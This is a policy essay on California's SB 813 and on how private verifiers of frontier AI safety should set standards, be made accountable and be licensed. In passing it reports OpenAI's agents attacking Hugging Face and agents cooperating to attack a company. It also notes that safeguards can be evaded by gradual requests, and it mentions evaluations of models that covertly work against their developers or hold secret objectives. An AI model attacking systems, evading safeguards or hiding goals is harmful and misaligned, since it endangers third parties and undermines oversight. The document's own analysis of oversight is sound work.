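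The lower level had a different weakness, because a minimum based on existing law is only as demanding as that law. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the developer decides much of what it promises in the framework. A developer could therefore meet the minimum more easily by promising less.

Newsom's executive order of September 2026 still tended to leave the judgment of standards to the verifiers. One proposal was to check companies' safety documents against standards "deemed adequate" by an IVO, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Under the November report, the state would make that judgment and establish standards for safety, security and transparency that refer to national and international ones, CalMatters reports. Licensed IVOs would turn these standards into testing procedures,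 carry out ongoing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

Accounts differ on who would have to meet this baseline. The Governor of California's announcement applies it to all AI companies, while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. The narrower version fits better because the report, according to CalMatters, deals only with catastrophic risk.

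This division of work resembles Hadfield and Clark's, and Hadfield advised on the report. How much the verifiers decide depends heavily on how precise the baseline is. If it only required companies to keep the risk of catastrophe low, verifiers would still decide what "low" meant.

### Turning a catastrophe into a test

Outcome standards work best for events that happen often enough to count. One example from Hadfield and Clark is how often fraudulent transactions are approved. A verifier could sample a bank's transactions automatically, and the agency could compare fraud rates among the clients of different verifiers. Catastrophes are too rare for this, and there is no agreed substitute to measure.

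SB 53's definition shows the difficulty. As CalMatters summarizes it, a catastrophic risk is a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or property damage through a cyberattack or an autonomous system. This specifies how bad the event must be but not how likely it may be. Suppose the state adds the missing number and requires that each developer's models have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing such an event. (This figure and the others in the example are invented.)

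Counting disasters can't show whether a developer keeps its yearly risk of disaster below 1 in 1,000. It would take about 3,000 developer-years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the risk was that low. With five frontier developers, that would take 600 years, and the models would have to stay equally safe throughout.

A verifier therefore has to break the target into parts that it can test. For a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage, the expected number per year is roughly the product of four quantities:

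- the number of serious attempts to use the model for an attack
- the share of attempts that get past the model's safeguards
- the share of those attempts that then succeed
- the share of successful attacks that cause more than $1 billion in damage

Suppose two verifiers both assume 100 attempts a year and expect 1 in 100 successful attacks to be that costly. Those two numbers cancel out, so the model meets the target if the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, multiplied by the share of those that then succeed, is at most 1 in 1,000.

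Verifier A tests what the model can do by switching off its safeguards and having it attack simulated company networks 300 times. The model never succeeds, which puts its success rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Verifier A then accepts the developer's own estimate that the safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. This lowers the estimated limit on the success rate to about 1 in 1,000, so the model passes.

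Verifier B tests the safeguards. It sends the model 3,000 separate requests for help with an attack, and the model refuses them all. This puts the share of such requests that get through below about 0.1%. Verifier B doesn't test the model's hacking ability and assumes that every attempt that gets past the safeguards succeeds. The result is again 1 in 1,000, and the model passes.

The two certificates would make the same claim on very different evidence. If the developer is wrong about its safeguards and they stop nothing, Verifier A's evidence supports only an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the risk, ten times the target. Verifier B's result depends on whether single requests resemble real attacks. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech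 companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. If users can get past the safeguards 5% of the time by building up to a request gradually, Verifier B's method gives a risk of 1 in 20, fifty times the target.

Verifier B would also miss attacks that nobody requested, like the one that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, because the model would have no request to refuse. SB 53 also addresses this kind of danger, since the California Legislature's digest of the bill refers to assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. Neither verifier tested the assumptions about how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage a successful one will do. If 1 in 10 successful attacks cost more than $1 billion, both calculations would understate the risk by a factor of ten.

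Outside assessors already examine different things at the same developer. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training based on rewards). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training.

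Their access probably differs too. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations. The four projects may complement one another well, since none is supposed to certify the company on its own. But if a law let each licensed verifier write its own standard, a developer might need to meet only one of those standards.

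Another possibility is to drop the pass mark. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, under which an evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report, judging its rigor and identifying any key claims the evaluator disputed. In the example, readers could learn that Verifier A had relied on the developer's estimate. This seems more honest than a certificate when the evidence is indirect. But in the accompanying essay, Amodei also wanted a model's release blocked if the model did not meet "high standards of safety," and a regulator can't make that decision without some kind of pass mark.

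### Flexible tests and a common floor

The main argument for leaving standards to verifiers is that fixed rules go out of date quickly. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, wrote that technical requirements in a statute "risk becoming obsolete before implementation." China's rules, for example, use refusal rates, which are a reasonable test for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. But developers now build models that use tools, run code and carry out multi-step tasks, so a danger may not appear in the answer to any single question.

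This is a good argument for flexible tests, but it doesn't apply as well to how much risk a standard allows. The threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion doesn't become obsolete when a developer releases a new model, and neither would a limit on the probability of harm on that scale. Verifiers therefore have a strong claim to choose and revise the tests but a much weaker one to decide how much risk the public should bear, even setting aside the democratic and constitutional objections.

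A public body can also revise tests, though the work increases as it adds standards. The Assembly's bill first required the commission to review its standards at least once a year. The committee changed this to "regularly" so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing them as they multiplied. The California Chamber of Commerce preferred established standards organizations, which it described as bringing together thousands of experts "over many years." That process is slow for products that, as Ball observed, developers update almost weekly.

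A common minimum standard would make certificates comparable and give developers less reason to look for the most lenient verifier. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) argues for consistent verification against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. Taylor, who established the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, also wants standardized testing tools to be public. Developers can train their models to pass public tests, but an agency could reduce this problem by publishing what a test measures while keeping the questions secret.

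If every verifier writes its own standard, a single state could end up with the kind of patchwork that TechNet feared across states. It would burden developers less than a patchwork across states, because each developer could pick one standard and ignore the rest, but buyers, courts and regulators would have to interpret them all.

Referring to existing standards doesn't solve this yet. Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," but the trade groups that opposed AB 1405 say AI auditing still lacks them.

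For frontier models, the state should probably set the acceptable level of risk and a minimum body of evidence, while verifiers choose the detailed tests and add tests beyond the minimum. In the cyberattack example, the state would set the assumptions about attempts and damage, and every verifier would have to measure both the safeguards and the model's abilities. Verifier A could no longer use the developer's estimate, and Verifier B would have to test long conversations as well as single requests. This would cost more, and the state would need experts to choose the numbers. Some of those numbers would be guesses, but all verifiers would use the same ones, and outsiders could challenge them.

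### Signs of a bad division

If the state leaves too much to verifiers, an early sign will be certificates that outsiders can't compare. The enacted SB 813 could make this hard to notice. An IVO doesn't have to file its first annual report until at least 12 months after it is licensed, so it could assess models for a year before it had to summarize its standards. It could also redact trade secrets and security details, as long as it described and justified the redactions. The agency would learn more, and sooner, if it had two verifiers assess the same model and compared what each measured and assumed.

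Letting applicants choose which risks to verify, as Virginia's original bill did, could also leave gaps. If no verifier applied to cover loss of control over an AI system, nobody would check for that risk, even if every verifier did its job properly. An agency can detect such gaps before anything goes wrong by comparing the risks named in its licenses with those named in the law.

If the state prescribed too much, almost every model would pass its tests, while verifiers' additional tests kept finding serious problems that the state's tests missed. Serious incidents might also reveal that the state was prescribing too much, but they are too rare to rely on.

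A minimum standard based on developers' own safety frameworks could fail without lowering the pass rate. Developers could rewrite their frameworks to promise less, and verifiers would correctly report that they were keeping their promises. The pass rate might even rise, so an agency would also have to track changes in the frameworks.

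## Whether privately written safety standards are legitimate

Private verifiers that write safety standards, or fill in the details of vague ones, partly decide how much danger the public has to live with. Critics of SB 813 objected that voters don't choose these verifiers and that the AI industry can influence them. They also argued that outsiders may be unable to read or contest the rules, and that the state endorses rules it doesn't control. Supporters answered that the government would still set the goals and license the verifiers, which fits some versions of the bill much better than others. How much control the government keeps also matters in court, because American judges ask who has the final decision when a legislature gives power to a private party.

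### Authors nobody elected

The staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the March 2025 bill as "outsourcing the critical role of government oversight." Three advocacy groups (the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity) objected that it would "privatize government regulatory authority." They pointed out that the bill gave the Attorney General no definition of acceptable risk or of independence from the industry, so private applicants would in effect define both. They wanted legislators to define these terms first.

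No labor union appears in the committees' lists of opponents in 2025 or 2026. The June 2026 version reserved one of the state commission's seven seats for someone representing workers' legal and economic interests, and another for civil society. The bill later dropped the commission, including both of those seats. Under the enacted law, as GovBuddy reproduces it, the agency consults labor and consumer groups "as appropriate."

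Hadfield and Clark call the problem behind these complaints the democratic deficit. They give the example of a technical report from ISO, the international standards organization, that offers statistical measures of bias in AI systems. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and regulators decide what counts as discrimination, and they answer to the public in ways ISO's engineers do not. Hadfield and Clark don't think opening up the engineers' meetings would fix this, because the engineers would still be making a political choice.

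The Omidyar Network, which supported SB 813, replied that the state would set the outcomes and independent experts would only verify whether AI systems achieved them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Fathom's *Open letter the merits of SB 813* likewise says the experts would remain "accountable to government leaders." Supporters can also point out that SB 53 already lets developers, who are also unelected, write their own safety frameworks.

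The comparison with SB 53 is a good argument for preferring verifiers to the status quo, but not to a public agency. The Omidyar Network's reply was reasonable when it was made, because the June 2026 version had a state commission write the standards. The reply doesn't fit the March 2025 bill, which left acceptable risk undefined, or the enacted law, which sets no safety outcomes. It fits the November 2026 recommendations best, provided the state's baseline is precise enough to be a real constraint.

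### Industry influence over the authors

A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Private standard-setters are vulnerable to capture because the industry employs most of the experts. Hadfield and Clark note that most of the people who write ISO's standards work for companies that will adopt them, while small businesses and public interest groups struggle to pay for full-time participation. They also cite Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe, who found that industry groups supplied on average 60–65% of the responses to proposals from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting rules.

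Under the March 2025 bill, the Attorney General would consider whether an applicant was independent of the AI industry. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff found that the bill set no threshold for independence, and the applicant would audit its own board and funding. The staff also expected competition for clients to lower standards. That danger depends largely on who chooses and pays the verifier.

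TechNet had the opposite worry, that a verifier without industry members would take an "overly academic" approach and overlook how companies test and fix their products internally. This worry has some merit, because people who have never trained a frontier model may not know where the dangerous behavior tends to appear. Public agencies are also vulnerable to capture, partly because they need the same experts.

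The enacted law is closer to TechNet's position. It guarantees places in the agency's working groups to the industry's engineers but not to consumers or workers. The groups only advise the agency, and engineers from rival companies may expose each other's self-serving arguments. But all their employers would benefit from cheap tests, and the largest might not mind tests that smaller rivals can't afford.

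### Rules that outsiders cannot read or contest

The California Chamber of Commerce feared that the commission would bypass the rulemaking procedures in the state's Administrative Procedure Act. The act requires agencies to publish proposed regulations and to take and respond to public comments, and it lets people challenge the result in court. These procedures protect anyone a rule affects, not only the businesses the Chamber represents. The Assembly committee's staff suggested that the bill's author tie the adoption of standards to this process.

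The enacted text has no such clause. It may not need one for the agency's own work, since the Administrative Procedure Act generally covers any standard that a state agency applies to a whole class of people. The criteria for licensing IVOs would probably qualify, so the public could comment on them. But the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover a private verifier's standards, so the public would have no right to comment on the tests that IVOs write.

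Senator McNerney's office announced the original bill in a press release, *McNerney introduces bill establish safety standards artificial intelligence while fostering*, which said that the verifiers' standards would be public. The January 2026 version would have partly fulfilled this promise. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the commission would have kept a public registry of IVOs and the standards they reported, and would have invited comment on its own findings. The enacted law requires the agency to publish its criteria, but it requires only summaries of the IVOs' own standards.

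Two courts have considered whether the public may read private standards for free once they have legal effect. Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that posts legal materials online, was a party to both cases.

In the United States, standards organizations sued the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org for copyright infringement after it posted their standards online. In 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that posting standards the government had incorporated into law was fair use, an exception to copyright, as long as the posting was noncommercial. The organizations kept their copyright, and the ruling doesn't require anyone to publish the standards. A 2020 Supreme Court ruling, *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org*, denied copyright to works that legislators and judges create as part of their official duties, but it doesn't cover standards written by private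 authors.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in March 2024, when it annulled the European Commission's refusal to release four technical standards, mostly on toy safety. Manufacturers did not have to follow these standards, but a product that met them was presumed to comply with EU law. The court held that this presumption made the standards part of EU law and created an overriding public interest in access to them. Hadfield and Clark expect the same principle to cover standards under the EU's AI Act.

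The May 2025 version of SB 813 gave certification a similar effect by creating a presumption that the developer had taken due care. Under the European reasoning, anyone injured by a certified model should have been able to read the standard behind the certificate. The American ruling gives weaker support for this because it concerned standards the government had incorporated into law, while the enacted SB 813 refers only to standards "identified" under the statute. If the agency identified an ISO standard, an injured person might have to buy it to find out what a completed audit proves.

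Secrecy is justified for test questions, which developers could train their models on, and for details of a model's weaknesses, which could help attackers. Neither reason applies to the level of risk a standard allows or the kinds of evidence it requires. People need to know both to argue that a standard is too weak.

### State approval without control of the content

The three advocacy groups read the March 2025 bill as obliging the Attorney General to license an applicant even if none met the bill's requirements. On that reading, the Attorney General would have had to give state approval to a plan that the office thought inadequate and couldn't correct.

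The enacted law removes that duty, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, found a similar problem in it. In *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter to the bill's author, the alliance argued that a license "can itself convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public," although the law sets no minimum experience for verifiers and doesn't require anyone to validate their methods.

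Supporters can reply that the agency may refuse or withdraw a license, and that it must publish a disclaimer that California does not endorse any AI system or model. But the disclaimer does not address the alliance's worry, which was that the state would appear to endorse the verifier. The power to refuse a license is a better answer, but the agency needs some basis for refusing. It could judge applicants by the benchmarks and methods they must submit, if its criteria require those methods to be sound.

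The alliance also objected to the clause that lets courts consider completed audits, because the law doesn't specify who identifies the standards for those audits, by what procedure, or how a court should tell whether a standard fits the harm in question. The alliance feared companies would feel obliged to buy audits as a defense. It asked unsuccessfully for a clause preventing plaintiffs from establishing negligence solely by the lack of an audit.

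The alliance also objects to fragmentation. *BSA calls for workable risk based AI rules in California* argues that the state is creating its own regime while national and international standards are still developing. Companies that operate everywhere would then face different auditing rules in different places. This objection is mainly about cost, and the alliance's remedy would make the legitimacy problem worse. It wants California to rely on bodies such as ISO, which has published more than 20 AI standards, but Hadfield and Clark direct their criticism of private standards largely at ISO's.

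OpenAI evidently did not share its trade association's objection. It announced its support for SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day Newsom signed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). California can reduce fragmentation by accepting methods from elsewhere while setting its own limits on risk.

### Accounting rules as a working example

According to the Senate floor analysis, Fathom defended private standards by comparing IVOs to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). It also mentioned cybersecurity frameworks from NIST, a federal agency, and LEED, a private rating system for green buildings. FASB is the closest precedent because it is a private body whose rules are in effect compulsory.

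Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power over the accounting of companies that sell shares to the public. Since 1973 the SEC has relied on a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), to write most of the rules. Under its regulations, the SEC presumes that financial statements are misleading if they depart from accepted accounting principles, so a listed company can't ignore FASB's rules.

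The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set conditions for recognizing a private accounting standard-setter such as the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Most of the trustees who oversee it must have had no association with an accounting firm for at least two years. Listed companies fund FASB through a compulsory fee, so none of them can punish it by withholding money. FASB publishes drafts for comment, debates them in open meetings and explains its decisions, and anyone can read the final rules online for free.

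The SEC can also overrule FASB. In 1977 FASB told oil and gas companies to use a single method of accounting for unsuccessful wells. In 1978, after smaller producers objected, the SEC declined to impose the rule.

Political control makes a standard more accountable, but it doesn't always make it stricter or protect the public. In the early 1990s FASB proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense. Companies lobbied against the plan, the Senate condemned it 88–9 in a nonbinding vote in 1994, and FASB retreated. It adopted the requirement only in 2004, after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. In this case the Senate was more responsive to the companies than FASB's private experts were.

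FASB also does a narrower job than an IVO would. It writes accounting rules, and separate firms audit companies against them. It has no competitors, so a company can't look for more lenient rules elsewhere. A verifier that writes its own standard, applies it and competes for clients has neither protection. FASB is a good precedent for one private body that writes a common AI standard under an agency's supervision, but a poor one for several IVOs that each write their own.

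### Private nondelegation in the federal courts

The U.S. Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress and forbids the government to deprive people of liberty or property without due process of law. Judges have drawn on these principles to develop the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much government power a private party can hold. The outcomes of these cases mostly depend on whether a public official keeps the final decision.

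In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives agree on hours and wages for the whole industry. Smaller producers had to comply with terms their competitors had helped to set. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form." Later courts abandoned the decision's narrow view of Congress's power over commerce, but they still rely on its limits on delegating regulatory power to private parties.

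Congress rewrote the coal law so that boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission.

Whether privately written rules are constitutional can depend on whether a government agency has the power to change them, as litigation over horse racing shows. In 2020 Congress put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of writing national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve rules that were consistent with the statute and couldn't rewrite them. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighboring states, held this arrangement unconstitutional in November 2022. Congress gave the FTC power to modify the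 rules a month later, and the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and nearby states, upheld the amended law in 2023.

The courts then divided over enforcement. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the amended system for writing rules but objected to the authority's power to investigate and punish, because the FTC reviewed its penalties only afterward. The Eighth Circuit disagreed two months later. In June 2025 the Supreme Court vacated both judgments and told the courts to reconsider. The 2024 opinions are no longer precedent, though their reasoning is still useful, and anyone drafting a statute would need to check what the two courts have held since.

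The same problem arose in a dispute over the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court found at a preliminary stage that Alpine would probably win on this point, because expulsion could destroy the firm before any public official had considered its case. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* treats the ruling as a warning to California's verifiers, but overstates it by saying the court held that FINRA had exceeded its authority.

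The most important recent decision is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. A private company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the rate that telecommunications carriers must pay. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme 6–3. The majority saw the company as an adviser because the FCC appoints its board, approves its budget, can revise its estimates and hears appeals from its decisions. The Court reached this result even though the estimates can take effect if the FCC doesn't act within 14 days.

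That decision strengthens the case for licensed verifiers because it lets an agency rely heavily on private work. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority, also doubted that private nondelegation is an independent doctrine. But the FCC had far more control over its private company than California's Attorney General would have had over a verifier under the March 2025 bill. If Congress had enacted that bill's ban on modifying plans, the law would have had the same feature that the Fifth Circuit rejected in 2022.

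### Limits on a state such as California

The rule that Congress may not give away its legislative power doesn't apply to state legislatures, but the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process does. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust v. Roberge* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle ordinance that let neighboring landowners block a home for poor elderly people by withholding their consent. The neighbors could refuse for selfish or arbitrary reasons, and no official could overrule them.

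Federal antitrust law adds another limit. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by practicing dentists was immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervised it. The supervisor has to review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or modify them. The ruling could matter if engineers from competing AI companies wrote a standard that kept smaller rivals out of the market.

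California also has its own nondelegation rule. Under *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the legislature must resolve the fundamental policy questions itself and provide safeguards against abuse of any power it delegates. The California Supreme Court let the city of Alhambra tie its firefighters' pay to what Los Angeles paid. Los Angeles had to pay those wages itself, so it had no reason to set them carelessly. By contrast, in *Bayside Timber v. Board of Supervisors* (1971), a California appeals court struck down the state's logging rules because the statute let timber owners write them without adequate standards or safeguards.

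An AI verifier falls between these cases. Unlike the large coal producers, which competed with the small ones, it doesn't compete with the developers it assesses. But it may depend on those developers for income, so it lacks the built-in restraint that the court found in Los Angeles.

### Three designs under these tests

Voluntary certification is legally the safest of the three. Courts worry about private coercion, and the enacted SB 813 involves almost none because developers don't have to hire a verifier. The practical pressure that the Business Software Alliance described is real, but a company that buys an audit to look careful in court is still choosing to buy it.

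Certification that changes the outcome of a lawsuit is harder to defend, because it affects injured people who never agreed to the verifier's standard. Legislatures have wide power to restrict lawsuits. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a federal cap on damages from nuclear accidents, but Congress had set that cap itself. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a private body's certificate would have defeated most claims based on a standard the body wrote. The legislature had not defined acceptable risk, which looks like the kind of fundamental question that *Kugler* requires it to answer. This version of the bill was probably the most exposed to a constitutional challenge.

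The May 2025 presumption was much safer. A plaintiff could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it, so a public judge made the final decision. The enacted clause is safer still because it makes an audit relevant but not conclusive.

Mandatory verification places the greatest burden on developers, but it isn't necessarily the design most vulnerable to legal challenge. California already requires car owners to get smog checks at licensed private stations, which is uncontroversial largely because the state sets the emission limits. A law could similarly require developers to hire a verifier while leaving officials to decide the consequences. Under the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, the federal center would have received the verifiers' findings and referred possible violations to the Attorney General, an arrangement that fits the model in *Sunshine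 Anthracite*.

A verifier that could stop a release on its own authority, or fine a developer as Hadfield and Clark's proposal allows, would have a weaker legal position. Under the reasoning in the Alpine case, the agency would probably have to review a serious penalty before it took effect. Developers' freedom to switch verifiers helps a little, since no single private body controls a developer, but not if every available verifier can impose the same penalty.

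### Safeguards to write into the law

The agency should set risk limits and minimum evidence requirements through notice and comment, publishing its proposals and responding to the comments it receives. This gives outsiders a say in the choices that matter most. California's ordinary procedure allows at least 45 days for comments, which is too slow to use every time a test changes. Verifiers could update their tests immediately, as long as they published each change and the agency could reverse it after hearing objections.

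**Publication.** Anyone should be able to read the full standard for free, including the version in force when a verifier assessed a particular model. Test questions and security details can go into a confidential annex that the agency sees in full. If the agency wants to use a standard that ISO or another publisher sells, it should negotiate free public access before giving it legal effect.

The Assembly committee's amendments to SB 813 would have given the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each to the state commission, after the advocacy group Encode objected that the governor had too many appointments. Any board that writes or approves standards could divide its appointments similarly and impose a waiting period on people who have recently worked for a developer. Seats alone won't help groups that can't afford experts, but an AI agency could pay them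 for useful contributions to its proceedings, as California's utilities regulator does for consumer groups.

A verifier's standard should take effect only after the agency approves it in writing and gives its reasons. The agency must be able to change the standard as well as reject it. Agency approval is the most valuable safeguard because it addresses the complaint that unelected people write the standards, and it brings the scheme close to those the Supreme Court upheld in 1940 and 2025. It is also the most expensive, because the agency has to employ officials who understand the tests well enough to judge them.

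**Appeal.** Developers should be able to challenge a verifier's finding before the agency and then in court. People whom a model harms, or could harm, should be able to ask the agency to review a certificate they think was granted too leniently. SB 813, as enacted, provides for neither. Penalties should normally wait for the agency's decision. If a model may be too dangerous for that delay, the verifier should report its evidence to the agency, and an official should decide whether to order a temporary halt.

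## Deciding which bodies get a license

The supervising agency has to decide which applicants are competent and independent enough to apply the standard, whoever writes it. California's law calls this decision "designation" and leaves most of it to the Government Operations Agency, whose criteria are due by May 1, 2027. Virginia's HB 797 was much more detailed before it became a study. The table compares its last detailed draft with two versions of SB 813.

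| Step | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813 as enacted | Virginia HB 797, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Attorney General | Government Operations Agency | State information technology agency |
| Application | Ten-part plan | Qualifications, proposed methods, supporting documents | Thirteen-part plan |
| Independence from | The AI industry | The party being assessed | The AI industry |
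| Security review | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Scope of license | Plan may cover one market segment | Not stated | Named risks and market segments |
| Term | Three years | None stated | None stated, but renewal carries a fee |
| Fees to the agency | None stated | None stated | Enough to cover its costs |

The FRONTIER Act leaves its licensing rules to the Commerce Department. California's November 2026 report proposes revoking the licenses of verifiers that lose their independence or competence, so applicants would presumably have to show both to get a license.

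### Evidence of competence

Under the enacted SB 813, which GovBuddy reproduces, an applicant submits its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks and methods, information on each of the agency's criteria, and any documents the agency needs to check these claims. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI model's risks, identify suitable metrics, and employ or engage people with "sufficient technical expertise," though the law doesn't define "sufficient."

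The plan Virginia required from applicants gave the agency more grounds for rejection. Besides defining acceptable risk, an applicant had to explain how it would monitor models after certifying them, make developers fix problems, and withdraw a certification. The original bill required every element of the plan to be adequate for at least one risk.

Still, a good plan is weak evidence that an applicant would find a dangerous flaw. An agency could test this directly by giving every applicant the same model with a hidden problem. Anthropic ran an exercise like this in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed was the only one that could query the model but not examine its training data or its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Four teams are a tiny sample, but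 the result suggests applicants should get the same access in a trial as in a real assessment.

California's law could make the competence test too narrow because its criteria concern an AI system or model "in operation." The agency might therefore license a body that knows only how to check released models, whereas the November report recommends that verification begin during training.

### Conflicts of interest

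California's March 2025 bill and Virginia's drafts called for independence from the AI industry as a whole. That standard is hard to apply to a verifier whose paying clients are all AI developers, though it sounds stricter than independence from the party being assessed. An agency would have to look at who owns the verifier, who sits on its board and how much it relies on any one client. The California bill took a step toward such a review by requiring an annual self-audit, which also covered the role of civil society representatives in evaluations.

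The enacted law lets a verifier accept market-rate payment from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Several ties between today's evaluators and developers fall outside that rule:

- METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).
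- Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, as CalMatters reports.
- Goodfire's researchers will help debug OpenAI's models during training, according to ITPro. If Goodfire later certified those models, it would be judging its own work.
- Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it without OpenAI's prior approval, Boise State Public Radio reports.

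None of these arrangements proves that an evaluator is biased, and evaluators may have to accept some of them to get any access. But applicants would not have to disclose them on a form that covered only fees.

Conflicts can also arise after licensing. An IVO reports relevant changes in its funding once a year. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 requires registered auditors to report changes within 90 days, but only if they affect the information the agency publishes about them. The licensing agency could learn about new major funders sooner by making prompt disclosure a condition of the license.

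### Security review

A verifier may hold unreleased models, details of how to defeat their safeguards, and test results about biological weapons. A thief who couldn't break into a developer might try its verifier instead. SB 813 lists cybersecurity lapses among the factors the agency must consider when suspending an IVO, but doesn't include cybersecurity in the criteria for licensing one. Those criteria are a minimum, so the agency could add a security test.

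The security requirements for a license should depend on what the verifier will hold. A body that queries a model on the developer's computers needs less protection than one that copies the weights or keeps a list of successful attacks. The agency could require bodies that hold such material to screen their staff and pass a penetration test, in which hired hackers try to break in. Small nonprofits would find this expensive. Letting them work on the developer's premises would cut the cost, but it would give the developer more control over the assessment.

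### Decision, term, renewal and fees

The Virginia General Assembly's February 2026 draft said the agency "may, but is not required to" issue a license, which let it turn down every applicant. The draft also barred civil suits over license denials, which might have left a rejected applicant with no way to challenge a biased decision. An agency should be free to refuse a license, but it should have to give its reasons and defend them on appeal.

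The regulator also has options between approval and refusal. For example, it could grant a provisional license and send an official to watch the verifier's first assessment.

Virginia's February draft made it harder for a verifier to change its methods after getting a license. The verifier had to notify the agency of any material change to its plan, and the agency had 180 days to reject the change. The verifier could use the new method during that time. This would let tests keep up with the technology, but 180 days is long enough for a developer to release a new model that the verifier has certified with a bad test.

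If licenses expire, a verifier has to prove its competence again to keep its license, and the agency doesn't have to build a case for removing it. The March 2025 bill's three-year term is long for frontier AI. In 2023 evaluators mostly tested chatbots, and by 2026 they were investigating hundreds of agents that had worked together to attack another company. But a one-year license would make it hard for a verifier to hire people or sign long contracts. A three-year license with a new hidden-problem trial each year would be a reasonable compromise.

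Virginia's application and renewal fees would have paid for processing applications and auditing verifiers. Such fees work badly when there are few verifiers. If the supervising office cost $3 million a year (an invented figure), five verifiers would owe $600,000 each, and two would owe $1.5 million each. A nonprofit might not be able to pay that much. Charging developers would raise the same money from companies that can afford it.

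The February draft also let the Virginia agency accept gifts and other private funds, with no exception for gifts from AI companies or would-be verifiers. An agency should not take voluntary payments from anyone with a stake in its licensing decisions.

### How many verifiers, and for which risks

Five frontier developers can support only about two verifiers that cover everything, so one option is to license a single body. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to FINRA, the brokerage regulator. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. A single body would keep scarce experts together and prevent developers from shopping for a lenient verifier. But it would be hard to replace if it failed,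 and a body founded by developers would struggle to show that it was independent of them.

Licensing verifiers by field could preserve some competition with fewer experts. As a hypothetical example, suppose a proper assessment takes five specialists in each of four fields: biology, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the developer's own security. Five verifiers licensed for everything would need 100 specialists, while two verifiers in each field would need 40. If there were five developers, each verifier in a field could have two or three as clients.

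Licensing verifiers by field can leave gaps, because some dangers cross fields. A model might hack a laboratory's ordering system to obtain a pathogen, and the biology and cyber verifiers might each assume that the other was checking for this. The agency would have to make one verifier responsible for the whole assessment or take on that responsibility itself.

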